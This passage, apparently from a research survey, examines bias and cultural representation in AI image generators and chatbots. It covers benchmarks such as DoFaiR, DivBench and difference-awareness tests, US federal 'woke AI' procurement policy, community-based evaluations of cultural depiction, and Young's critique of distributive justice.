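| Instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% |

Wan and colleagues report an average loss of accuracy of 11.03 per cent relative to the scores for plain prompts. One row of the gender results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, probably because of a copying error, so that part of the data needs caution, but the loss on race does not depend on it. In the race tests, images became more diverse in 54.7 per cent of cases, and in nearly two-thirds of those they also became less accurate.

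DALL·E 3 got more than a third of its racial classifications wrong even without a diversity instruction, and adding one raised the error rate by 8.5 percentage points. Removing diversity steering would therefore not make a generator historically accurate.

The remedy in the last two rows adds facts about who took part in the event to the image model's prompt. A language model writes these facts, using either its training or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Prompting the language model only to reason step by step worked less well on gender. Its reasoning sometimes correctly identified the participants as all men but still included a plan to add women because of the diversity instruction.

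Scores were higher with Wikipedia than with plain prompts. However, the comparison favours the Wikipedia method, because it finds its facts with the same search procedure the researchers used to create the answer key. A system that used other sources, or had to depict an event Wikipedia covers badly, would probably gain less.

DoFaiR also contains only prompts about history, so a model that never diversified anything would do well on it. Friedrich and colleagues built the DivBench benchmark to measure both kinds of error. Twenty of its 60 prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open, and the other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", imply a gender or a race. A model loses recall if it shows too few groups for "farmer" and loses precision if its images for "pope" include groups that don't belong.

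Most of the models in this test had high precision and low recall, so they showed too little diversity more often than misplaced diversity. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but added inappropriate groups more often than the others. The best results came from rewriting prompts to take account of context. The software queried a language model several times about which genders and ancestries fitted the subject, and added a gender or ancestry to the prompt only if the majority of answers supported it. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method had higher precision and recall than both random steering and Firefly.

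Sixty prompts is a small sample, and some of the labels are doubtful. DivBench lists "Roman legionary" among the prompts with an assigned race, although the Roman army recruited around the Mediterranean, including in North Africa and Syria. An overly strict answer key would penalise historically accurate output.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) rewrites users' prompts using a database of about 1,200 short statements about stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. The software retrieves the five statements closest to the user's prompt, and a language model uses them to write a new version. The software then scores the new prompt for bias and cultural fit and compares its meaning with the original's. It accepts the prompt if it passes both checks, and otherwise tries again, up to five times. If the user asks for "a female nurse", the rewriter must keep the nurse female and may vary only her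 other traits.

In a comparison using Stable Diffusion, the method reduced racial imbalance far more than an earlier prompt-based technique. With two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro, it made results worse on some measures. Its developers attribute this to safety filters and conflicts between cultural cues. The method also relied on GPT-4o to check its own output. The rule about stated traits would not have prevented Gemini's female popes, because the word "pope" implies a gender without naming one. Friedrich and colleagues found that models handle implied traits less well than stated ones.

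### Difference awareness in text

Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described the US military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or a stated value call for it.

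Most fairness tests cannot detect when a model fails to treat groups differently where it should. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 gave better scores to models that treated all groups alike. Their own benchmark has eight tests of 2,000 questions each. Four are factual, so anyone with the right information should agree on the answers, and the other four depend on values.

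| Test | Type | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Factual | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Factual | Which group is over-represented in a job |
| Law | Factual | Where US law lets an employer or institution treat groups differently |
| Asylum | Factual | Which religious group has the better claim to asylum in the United States |
| Assumptions | Value-based | Which of two assumptions about people would do more harm |
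| Phrases | Value-based | Which of two phrases would do more harm |
| Affirmative action | Value-based | Which group, if any, should get extra help to enter a job |
| Cultural appropriation | Value-based | Who, if anyone, should avoid a practice such as wearing a war bonnet |

In one legal question, a clothing shop bans all headwear, and the task is to pick which item it might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion. The questions are less varied than their number suggests, because the legal test consists of 66 situations, each rephrased about 15 times.

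In each test, half of the questions call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. Every question offers three answers: one group, the other group, or both the same. On the questions that call for different treatment, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong group, and *C* the number of times it answers "the same". On the questions that call for equal treatment, let *D* and *E* be the number of times it wrongly picks the first or the second group. The two metrics are

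DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model recognises. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model singles out a group even though the differences don't matter. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that singled out a group on every question, and chose the correct one whenever there was one, would have a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of 0.5.

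Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new metrics, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, which suggests that the problem came from how companies had trained their models to behave.

The researchers then tried four debiasing prompts, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". These lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. After the instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in a job would reply that neither sex was. The asylum test was the exception, perhaps because the instruction made models more willing to grant one group a claim than to deny both.

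The drop was larger on the value-based tests, but it is weaker evidence of a fault there. One of the four prompts said that the law forbade the model to consider any protected characteristic, so a model that declined to recommend extra help for black applicants was following its instructions. The reversals on factual questions are stronger evidence, because an instruction about fairness doesn't change who works in an occupation.

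### Whether models lack the ability or fall back on a simple rule

Models newer than those from 2024 still do badly when they answer directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, ran the four value-based tests on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. On the affirmative-action test, its DiffAware was 76.8 per cent when it answered directly and averaged 24.8 per cent after three follow-up prompts. Two of the prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and the third repeated the question.

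Zhang and colleagues argue that models often have the ability but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. Their remedy has two stages. The model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls and decides which one fits the case. One principle gives everybody equal basic liberties, and the other allows inequalities that most benefit the worst off. The model then answers the question.

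This method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 comparisons, each pairing one model with one test. The other methods included a prompt that stated the two principles without splitting the task, and one that gave the model worked examples from the same test. Some gains were very large. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, rose from 11.8 to 79.1 per cent on affirmative action.

The researchers also examined individual neurons in seven of the models. In six of them, when the model answered directly, the neurons linked with equal treatment were more active than those linked with different treatment in over 70 per cent of cases. This is consistent with the models defaulting to equal treatment.

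However, DiffAware gives higher scores to models that single out groups, and some of the improvement came from doing so too often. With the two-stage method, GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score on affirmative action rose from 76.8 to 89.7 per cent, but its accuracy across all the questions fell from 60.4 to 51.9 per cent. These figures imply that its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from about 44 to 14 per cent. In the first stage, it called for different treatment in 96.7 per cent of cases, although only half required it.

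Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first-stage verdict with the correct one or its opposite. The verdict mattered greatly on affirmative action, where GPT-5.6 Luna answered 85.9 per cent of all questions correctly when given correct verdicts. It often made little difference on the tests about harmful assumptions and phrases. On assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B had a DiffAware of 66.1 per cent with correct verdicts and 64.6 per cent with wrong ones, compared with 45.5 per cent when it answered directly. The first stage must therefore help on these tests for some reason other than judging the case correctly, which weakens the theory behind the method. The affirmative-action results suggest that models can act on a difference once told that it matters, but are poor at judging whether it does.

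### Who decides which differences matter

The value-based tests have answer keys that many people would dispute. One question asks which of two groups should get more effort in recruiting management analysts, and the keyed answer is black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer that neither group needs extra effort, and the test would score that disagreement as a lack of awareness. In a cultural question, the keyed answer is that an atheist should avoid wearing a nazar, the blue glass amulet against the evil eye, while a Turkish person may wear it, though shops in Turkey sell nazars to tourists of every belief.

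Wang and colleagues acknowledge that four of the eight tests are explicitly about the United States and that the others probably rest on Western values. An Indian version of the affirmative-action test would need to include caste, which India's reservation system uses. Law also varies between countries and changes over time, and the legal test reflects US law at the end of 2024. The researchers recommend that users choose only the tests that match their purposes and values, and advise against averaging all eight into one score. This is a good solution if people follow it. If a company advertised a high score on the value-based tests as proof of fairness, the score would show only that its model agrees with the values built into those tests.

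A more serious worry is that allowing models to treat groups differently encourages prejudice. A model that has learned that group differences often matter may also treat groups differently when assessing a job or loan application. Wang and colleagues partly share this worry. They warn that different treatment in the wrong setting is unfair discrimination and can make group differences look fixed. When they prompted models to notice differences, DiffAware rose but CtxtAware fell, and they doubt that any single prompt can teach a model when to differentiate.

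The worry applies much less to factual questions. A model that correctly states when US law protects wearing a hijab is no more prejudiced than an employment lawyer who does the same. For decisions about individuals, such as who gets an interview, equal treatment is a sensible default for a chatbot, and a company that wants exceptions should specify them and test for overuse. A model that treats groups differently everywhere could harm many applicants before anyone noticed, whereas a user who is wrongly told that two groups face the same rule can correct the error by looking up the rule.

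### The US order against "woke" AI

The Gemini images became an argument for federal policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It cites one AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order names no companies, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects its examples with Gemini and Meta's image tool Imagine.

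The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and put historical accuracy first. They must also be ideologically neutral, meaning their developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

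This definition treats changing the race of the Founding Fathers, which contradicts a fact, the same as varying the race of an unnamed firefighter, which does not. The order doesn't address whether the mix of firefighters that a model produces without steering is neutral. But it allows vendors to comply by disclosing their judgments, for instance by publishing the hidden instructions they give a model. A company that openly explained how it varies the race of firefighters would have a better case than one that varied it secretly. Users have reason to want at least this disclosure, whether or not they like steering.

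The order also applies differently to the two halves of the difference-awareness benchmark. Its demand for truth supports the factual tests, since a model that denies a real difference between men and women to seem unbiased distorts facts about sex. But the answers to the affirmative-action test would probably count as DEI under the order.

The government's instructions to agencies are milder than the order. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality rule but leaves out the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, even though David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

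The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, materials for users, and a way to report biased outputs. For riskier uses, they can also request hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. Agencies should apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable", so the requirements are weaker for the kind of product that prompted the order than for chatbots. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

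Departments have since written their own rules. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory requirements for the whole department in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory but gave them contract templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

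The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has moved further from the order's language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its draft contract clause, and commenters disliked the phrase "unbiased AI principles", among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately, and must report within seven days any significant change that makes the model's outputs more biased (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause will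 work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The clause lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The clause's effect will depend largely on which tests officials choose. The budget office's guidance mentions a common test that gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics and compares the answers. If officials extended this test to pairs that differ only in the group they mention, and counted every difference in the answers as bias, they would penalise a model for correctly saying that American men must register for the draft and women need not.

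## Whether a culture is depicted well, and who judges

DoFaiR and DivBench check which groups appear in a picture, but not the food, clothes or buildings. A generator could draw a Ugandan family for "breakfast in Kampala" and still put them in a house that nobody in Kampala would recognise. Cultural representation covers these details too. They are harder to score than demographic shares, because no census records what an ordinary breakfast looks like and someone who knows the place has to judge.

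### Five things to test

An evaluator can break cultural representation into five parts. Coverage is whether a model can depict a culture and how often it does. Accuracy of detail is whether the clothes, food, rites and buildings are right. Variety is whether the pictures include the culture's different regions, classes and religions. Absence of stereotype is whether the model avoids repeating a few stock features. The last part is whether members of the culture recognise the result as theirs.

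*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest scheme for organising such tests. In their framework, a model must first detect that a request depends on culture, as a question about a typical breakfast does. It must then identify which culture the user means, or say that the request is ambiguous. A model that describes a Western church wedding when asked about Christian weddings in Kerala fails at this second step. Dev and colleagues then assess the answer itself for the accuracy and breadth of its knowledge, the range of life it shows and its fit with local manners.

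An evaluator can check some of these qualities by looking up facts, such as the ingredients of a regional dish. Others, such as whether a reply sounds polite, need human raters or a model trained on their ratings. Dev and colleagues warn that raters from a dominant culture may call a model fluent simply because it meets their own expectations. They also advise against a single overall score, and say that users may wrongly take a high one as proof that a system is safe in their setting. The framework is a plan for testing and includes no results on how well models do.

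### Erasure, exoticism and mixed-up neighbours

Corvi and colleagues define erasure as treating a socially important difference as if it did not exist, a definition that applies easily to pictures. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the global South looked for harmful failures in image generators. The prompt "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu imagery, leaving out the country's other religions. A participant from Karnataka, in the south, found that a prompt for an Indian bride produced only North Indian ceremonies. Erasure can also be total. A workshop participant from Myanmar told the *Back to the Communities* team that he had tried almost every AI platform and none could produce a recognisably Rohingya picture.

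Exoticism presents a culture as strange, gaudy or stuck in the past. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, participants reviewed paintings that models made of "Queer South Asia". One called the colours "gaudy", and another pointed out that the models used a wider range of palettes and styles for Western subjects.

Generators also mix neighbouring cultures. In the same study, a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day produced pictures with Hindi text. The day honours people who died demanding official status for Bengali, so the wrong script defeats the purpose of the picture, though an outsider would probably not notice.

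These failures need different remedies. More photographs of a neglected culture may reduce erasure, but they can make exoticism worse if tourists took them. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that tourists took about 47 per cent of the photographs from under-represented countries in one large collection.

### Twenty cultures shown equally often

Suppose a company asks its image generator for pictures of people on their way to work in 20 cultures and gets 100 for each. The pictures show people from ten of the cultures in a normal range of clothes, but people from the other ten only in festival clothing. The figures below are invented.

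| Measure, per culture | Ten cultures in varied dress | Ten cultures in festival dress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pictures | 5% | 5% |
| Pictures with correctly drawn garments | 95% | 95% |
| Pictures with festival clothing | 5% | 100% |
| Pictures that members accept as a normal working day | 90% | 4% |

Coverage is perfect, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from equal shares is 0. The garments are also accurate, but the images give the impression that people in half the cultures always wear traditional costume. If the company reports only the average acceptance rate of 47 per cent, a reader can't tell whether all 20 cultures did moderately badly or ten did very badly.

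As with the invented chief executives, the fault shows only across the whole set of pictures, so a rater who sees one picture per culture will miss it. Maximizing variety would not fix it. With two kinds of dress, entropy is highest when half the pictures show each kind, so festival clothing would appear ten times as often as it does in pictures of the well-depicted cultures. Variety in dress needs a target proportion, as gender does, and the people who know how often anyone wears festival clothing are mostly members of the culture.

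### How a community evaluation works

The practice of asking a culture's members how well it is depicted goes back largely to *AI's Regimes of Representation*, which Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google published in 2023. They recruited through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. They received 219 responses, and the final group had 15 participants from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh. Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups and suggested prompts between them. The researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts and showed participants the images that four models generated.

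Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues expected accuracy where a subject has an agreed appearance, such as Lahore's Badshahi Mosque or a cricket bat, but they did not expect a single correct picture of "a South Asian family". They were annoyed that models could imitate Monet but not well-known painters from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. The researchers say that their participants, who all spoke English, probably came mainly from the urban upper classes. They call the study community-centred rather than participatory because they chose which pictures to show.

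*Back to the Communities* added scoring to this kind of discussion. The team, from three British universities, had planned to build a checklist of cultural elements. In three online workshops with 34 people, participants with expertise in cultural studies warned them against a universal test. Others said the pictures felt "kind of off" but could not say why, which no checklist would have recorded. The team therefore designed a procedure that small groups could use to judge how their own cultures were depicted.

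It covered eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. A member of the research team from each country recruited others from the same culture, choosing people who were easy to reach. The 16 outside evaluators they recruited were 13 women and three men, aged 21 to 57.

Before seeing any pictures, each evaluator wrote a short statement about their background and noted what a good picture should include and avoid. This order makes it harder to lower one's standards to fit the results. The team used Gemini to make three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, 312 pictures in all, on themes such as a birthday party, breakfast or a person in a named city. Evaluators used five-point scales to rate how well each picture answered the prompt and reflected reality, how coherent it was, and their own satisfaction and feelings. They also answered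 yes or no to whether it was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning. Each group then met to discuss its scores.

Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures, and they found about half of those demeaning too. Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh and Ugandan evaluators said that the clothing came from their culture but was over-patterned, excessive and out of date for the wearer's age or region. The Pakistani group said that the shalwar kameez, an everyday tunic and trousers, looked like a stage costume. Ugandan evaluators, who judged 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning, objected that even pictures of Kampala showed thatched huts and rural poverty. Pictures of Irish birthday parties included leprechaun hats and shamrocks.

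Some scores would have been misleading without the discussions. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to family pictures that repeatedly showed people drinking. They had laughed at the pictures, but one also said that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". Across the groups, emotional ratings did not closely follow reports of stereotypes or demeaning content, so a company that measured only satisfaction would miss some of the harm.

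With three people per country and one image generator, the study is too small to estimate how often image generators stereotype. Gemini also seemed to reuse earlier results for similar prompts, which would make the three pictures more alike than independent attempts. The study is more useful for identifying what is wrong with a picture. A comment such as "the garment is right but nobody wears it to work" helps an engineer more than a score of 2 out of 5.

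### Automated tests and how far they agree with people

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) used 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries to collect 3,637 pictures from four models. Three raters from the country concerned judged each picture. The test separates explicit expectations, which the prompt states, from implicit ones, which a local person would take for granted. If the prompt asks for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the couple is explicit, while the priest and the sacred fire are implicit.

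Raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44 per cent of cases. About 68 per cent of those cases involved errors in what the prompt stated, and 49 per cent involved errors in what it only implied, with some overlap. Models therefore often failed to follow plain instructions as well as lacking local knowledge. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned errors in what the prompt stated, whereas raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about missing rituals, dress or settings.

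Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Nayak and colleagues checked whether existing scoring programs could replace them. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On how well pictures matched their prompts, the best program's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings. This was close to the raters' correlation with one another, but that was itself only 0.38. VIEScore, one of the two best programs, also explained its ratings, but its explanations matched the raters' complaints poorly, at 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5.

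Rege and colleagues used CuRe, a set of 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, to test how much information a model needs in the prompt before it draws an artefact correctly. A model that has learned an artefact well should need only its name. One generator drew a bank when given only the name "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling. With "Ghana" added, it drew a man, and with "dumpling" as well, it drew something a Ghanaian would still find generic.

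One of their scores compares a picture made from the name alone with two pieces of text:

score = ½ [sim(picture, name) + sim(picture, description)]

Here "sim" is a similarity that a separate AI model calculates, and the description gives the artefact's category, its country or both. For the toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador, the score is high if the picture looks like a toquilla and seems connected with Ecuador.

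Three workers from each country then rated the pictures. This kind of score correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with their ratings of whether such a picture could be found in their country, and at 0.29 to 0.45 with their ratings of how closely it resembled real photographs. Programs seem better at recognising an object than at judging whether it belongs in a place. The workers' question would also fail to detect the bad depiction of the ten cultures in the earlier example, because festival clothing can be found in those cultures and a picture of it would deserve a high rating.

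Rege and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.17 to 0.27 with people's ratings on the same question. It overlooked local details and sometimes praised an image for matching the wrong culture, such as for Chinese features in a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival. Newer models may judge better, but general improvement in AI does not guarantee it. Among image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 in about 93 per cent of comparisons of general quality, yet CuRe's raters gave them 2.99 and 2.72 out of 5 for cultural representativeness.

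### The values that pictures convey

A picture can show every object accurately and still suggest how people ought to treat one another. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test of this with six image generators and 960 everyday scenes. The prompts did not specify which values to show. For "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", a generator could draw pupils raising their hands before a lecturing teacher, or a teacher leaning in to listen to a child.

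The scenes cover six dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, three AI models looked for visible evidence of either side, and a majority vote decided which side or sides a picture supported. If *A* pictures support only one side, *B* only the opposite side and *C* both, the score is

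*S* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Suppose 20 pictures suggest only hierarchy, 60 only equality and 20 both. The score for hierarchy is then (20 − 60)/100, or −0.4. Pictures with no evidence for either side do not count.

Output from all six generators leaned towards equality over hierarchy, individual choice over group duty, care over competition, long-term thinking over short-term, and enjoyment over restraint. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese shifted no dimension by more than 0.09 on average. Naming a country had a larger effect. Setting English prompts in China instead of the United States raised the hierarchy score by 0.31, but output from most systems still leaned towards equality. Tests of three commercial systems in Hindi and Thai gave similar results.

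The evidence for this sameness is fairly good. Two methods of searching the pictures for evidence agreed on every dimension but one of the six, tolerance of uncertainty. On 60 pictures that people also reviewed, the better method matched the majority human judgement 84.2 per cent of the time, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.65.

Similar pictures for different cultures aren't necessarily inaccurate, however. In one set, parents and children drew up the house rules together, as many Chinese families do. Hofstede's scores are national averages, so they cannot show that a particular scene is false. The finding matters more for variety than for accuracy, because users in very different places will keep seeing much the same kind of classroom and family.

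### When authentic detail looks like a stereotype

One of Lyu and colleagues' examples shows a guest meeting a host. When the prompt set the scene in China, one generator made the host an older man in a Zhongshan suit, the buttoned jacket associated with Sun Yat-sen and Mao. The guest bowed slightly and held out an object with both hands. A viewer might see this as an accurate depiction of good manners or as a cliché.

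Members of a culture face the same difficulty. In the workshops for *Back to the Communities*, a participant from South Africa thought a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village was true to daily life in rural Africa. A participant from Britain thought the children looked regimented, as in charity campaigns, compared with those in a picture whose prompt named no place, who were exploring something like a museum. Both could be right, since the first was judging whether the scene was realistic and the second was judging how it differed from the other picture.

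Participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* accepted headscarves in a picture of Eid but objected to seeing them on Muslim women in every picture, whatever the subject. An evaluator can build a workable test based on this distinction by checking whether the prompt gives a reason for a detail and how often the detail appears without one.

Identifying stereotypes requires looking at many pictures together. Nayak and colleagues showed raters one picture per model for each prompt, and admit that this makes stereotypes hard to identify. Their raters called between 10 and 16 per cent of each model's pictures stereotypical, far below the three-quarters in *Back to the Communities*. The groups in that study had seen dozens of pictures of their own country, so they were better placed to notice a pattern, but the two studies also used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the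 gap.

A stereotype may also offend no one. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in all of their pictures but called none demeaning, because Switzerland uses the same idealised images to attract tourists. The Ugandan group, by contrast, feared its pictures would drive tourists away. Counting stereotypes without considering what they suggest about people would treat the two cases as equally serious.

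### Choosing the judges

Members of a culture often disagree. *Back to the Communities* measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over all questions, it was 0.53 in the Pakistani group, 0.01 in the South Korean group and −0.06 in the Nigerian group.

Some of this disagreement arises because one rater knows something the others don't. A Gemini image showed a Swiss man in lederhosen, which are Bavarian. The two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the only German-speaking one gave it 1. The average of 3.3 would make the picture look passable, even though the person who knew most about the clothes had rejected it. In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator objected that faces with double eyelids reinforced a harmful beauty standard.

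High agreement can also be a sign that a panel's members are too alike. The Pakistani and Irish groups, which agreed well, each consisted of women of similar ages. A company that chose its panels for consistency would tend to choose people who resemble one another.

A study must also decide whether to include people who have moved abroad. *AI's Regimes of Representation* accepted members of the South Asian diaspora. Nayak and colleagues required raters to be nationals who were born in the country, spent most of their childhood there and still live there, although they relaxed the residence rule for China. In *Back to the Communities*, Irish evaluators living abroad objected to the pints of Guinness more than residents did, because they had encountered the same joke as an insult. In the Nigerian group, the only resident found one picture demeaning, while two men living abroad rated it highly.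 She was also the only woman, so her reasons may have had nothing to do with where she lived.

These groups are too small to establish a general difference. Residents can probably better judge what life looks like now, while emigrants can probably better judge how outsiders use a stereotype. A test of accuracy should therefore rely mainly on residents, and a test of harm should include both.

An average can easily hide a minority's low ratings. If 90 members of a majority give a model's pictures 4 out of 5 and 10 members of a minority give them 1, the mean is 3.7. A rival model that everybody rates at 3.6 would rank lower, although nobody finds its pictures bad. Small panels often contain no minority members. Dalits make up about 17 per cent of India's population, so a panel of three raters drawn at random would include no Dalits 57 per cent of the time (0.83³) and would have a Dalit majority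 only about 8 per cent of the time.

Who judges a depiction matters because the majority may not know what is missing. A Dalit academic in *AI's Regimes of Representation* saw that a picture of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs, which other Indian raters could easily have accepted as correct. Even specialists can miss such details. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) uses broad labels such as "Dalit" and "Indigenous", and acknowledges that the researchers' own experience does not let them identify details particular to smaller groups.

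### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to publish who the raters were and report their scores by group. *Back to the Communities* recommends stating raters' backgrounds and recording their discussions alongside the scores. Readers could then see that one Swiss rater rejected the lederhosen and why. But subgroups quickly become tiny, and nobody can recruit a panel for every caste, region, age and religion in every country. An evaluator has to choose the divisions most likely to matter for the product, and will sometimes choose wrongly.

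A model that is unsure could offer pictures from several settings or, as workshop participants suggested, tell the user that it doesn't know enough about a culture to draw it. The participants added that some small communities may not want their culture used for training, and that a model should refuse requests about them. Refusal respects a community that wants to stay out, but it would be another form of erasure for Rohingya users who want to be included. A developer would have to ask each community what it wants, and decide who can answer for it.

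Nayak and colleagues had a language model add missing cultural details (objects, family roles and settings) to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country. The pictures' average VIEScore rating rose from 7.3 to 8.4. This is promising, but VIEScore's ratings of how well pictures match prompts correlate at only 0.30 with people's ratings. The method could also produce the stock details that Urman and colleagues found in commercial prompt rewriting.

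*Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* describes a more adjustable method. The researchers train a copy of an image model on pictures of one country and subtract the original model's parameters from the copy's. The difference, τ, is the "cultural vector". They then add a fraction of it back to the original parameters θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + ατ

Changing α adjusts the balance between fitting the culture, exaggerating it and inventing details. Most of the experiments used α = 0.7. On one benchmark, vectors learned from AI-generated pictures raised a combined score for these three qualities from 3.75 to 4.46 out of 5. GPT-4o assigned the scores, and the images came from an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Simply adding the vectors for several countries made them interfere with one another, a serious drawback for a product with users worldwide. Members of the culture would still have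 to help set α, because the right value depends on how much festival clothing is too much.

*AI's Regimes of Representation* paid each participant the local equivalent of about $300, or roughly $10,800 for three countries, not counting staff time. A company may replace its model within months and would then have to pay for new judgments. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every new version and can catch gross failures, such as drawing a bank when asked for banku. But they agree only weakly with people's judgments, so a company should not use them to certify that a culture is well depicted. It could run the tests first and spend its panels' time on whole sets of pictures, where exoticism and missing groups are easiest to see.

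Even a well-chosen panel can favour the customs of whoever dominates the culture. Dev and colleagues note that communities constantly challenge and change their norms, so a test that rewards conformity may reinforce oppressive ones. They propose writing down the norms behind each test, so that developers can decide openly to override a harmful one. This makes the choice visible to critics, but it gives the developer the final say over which of a community's norms are harmful.

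## Equal shares or equal standing: the philosophical argument

A developer who overrides a community's norm because it is harmful needs to explain what the harm is, and political theorists offer two accounts. Some hold that justice concerns who gets what, including jobs, income and rights. Others hold that it also concerns standing, or whether people can deal with one another as equals. A group can lack standing even if its members have a fair share of everything an auditor could count. The main texts in this dispute date from the 1990s, before image generators were a concern, but researchers now use them to argue about what a generator should draw.

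### Young's objection to the language of shares

When Iris Marion Young published *Justice and the Politics of Difference* in 1990, most philosophers of justice saw their subject as how benefits and burdens should be divided. They included John Rawls, the most influential of them, and many of his socialist critics. Young agreed that division matters, and wrote that supplying basic goods to people in severe need must come first. But she thought defining justice this way had two faults.

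One problem with focusing on shares is that it draws attention away from the institutions that produce them. She described an Ohio city where a major employer announced that it would close its plant. Residents snickered at talk of compensation because they objected to a private company having the power to put half the city out of work without consulting anyone. She also thought that clerical workers who typed numbers all day at a monitored speed would still have a grievance even if they earned $30,000 a year.

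The other fault appears when theorists extend the idea of distribution to power, opportunity or self-respect. This makes them look like objects that people own, when they are features of how people treat one another. *Rights as property* quotes Young's statement that "Rights are relationships, not things." A right to vote, for instance, is a rule about what citizens and officials may do, so no government could provide it by dividing up a stock.

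Young's closest example to AI is television. Black critics complained that the industry mostly showed black people as criminals, maids and schemers, and Arab Americans complained that they saw recognisable Arabs only as terrorists or gaudy princes. Young took these as complaints about unjust images, separate from complaints about income or jobs. An auditor could measure much of this by counting, for example, how many Arab characters are terrorists. But the count matters because of what viewers come to expect of Arabs, so it is better understood as evidence of the wrong than as the wrong itself.

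### Respect, esteem and the need for recognition

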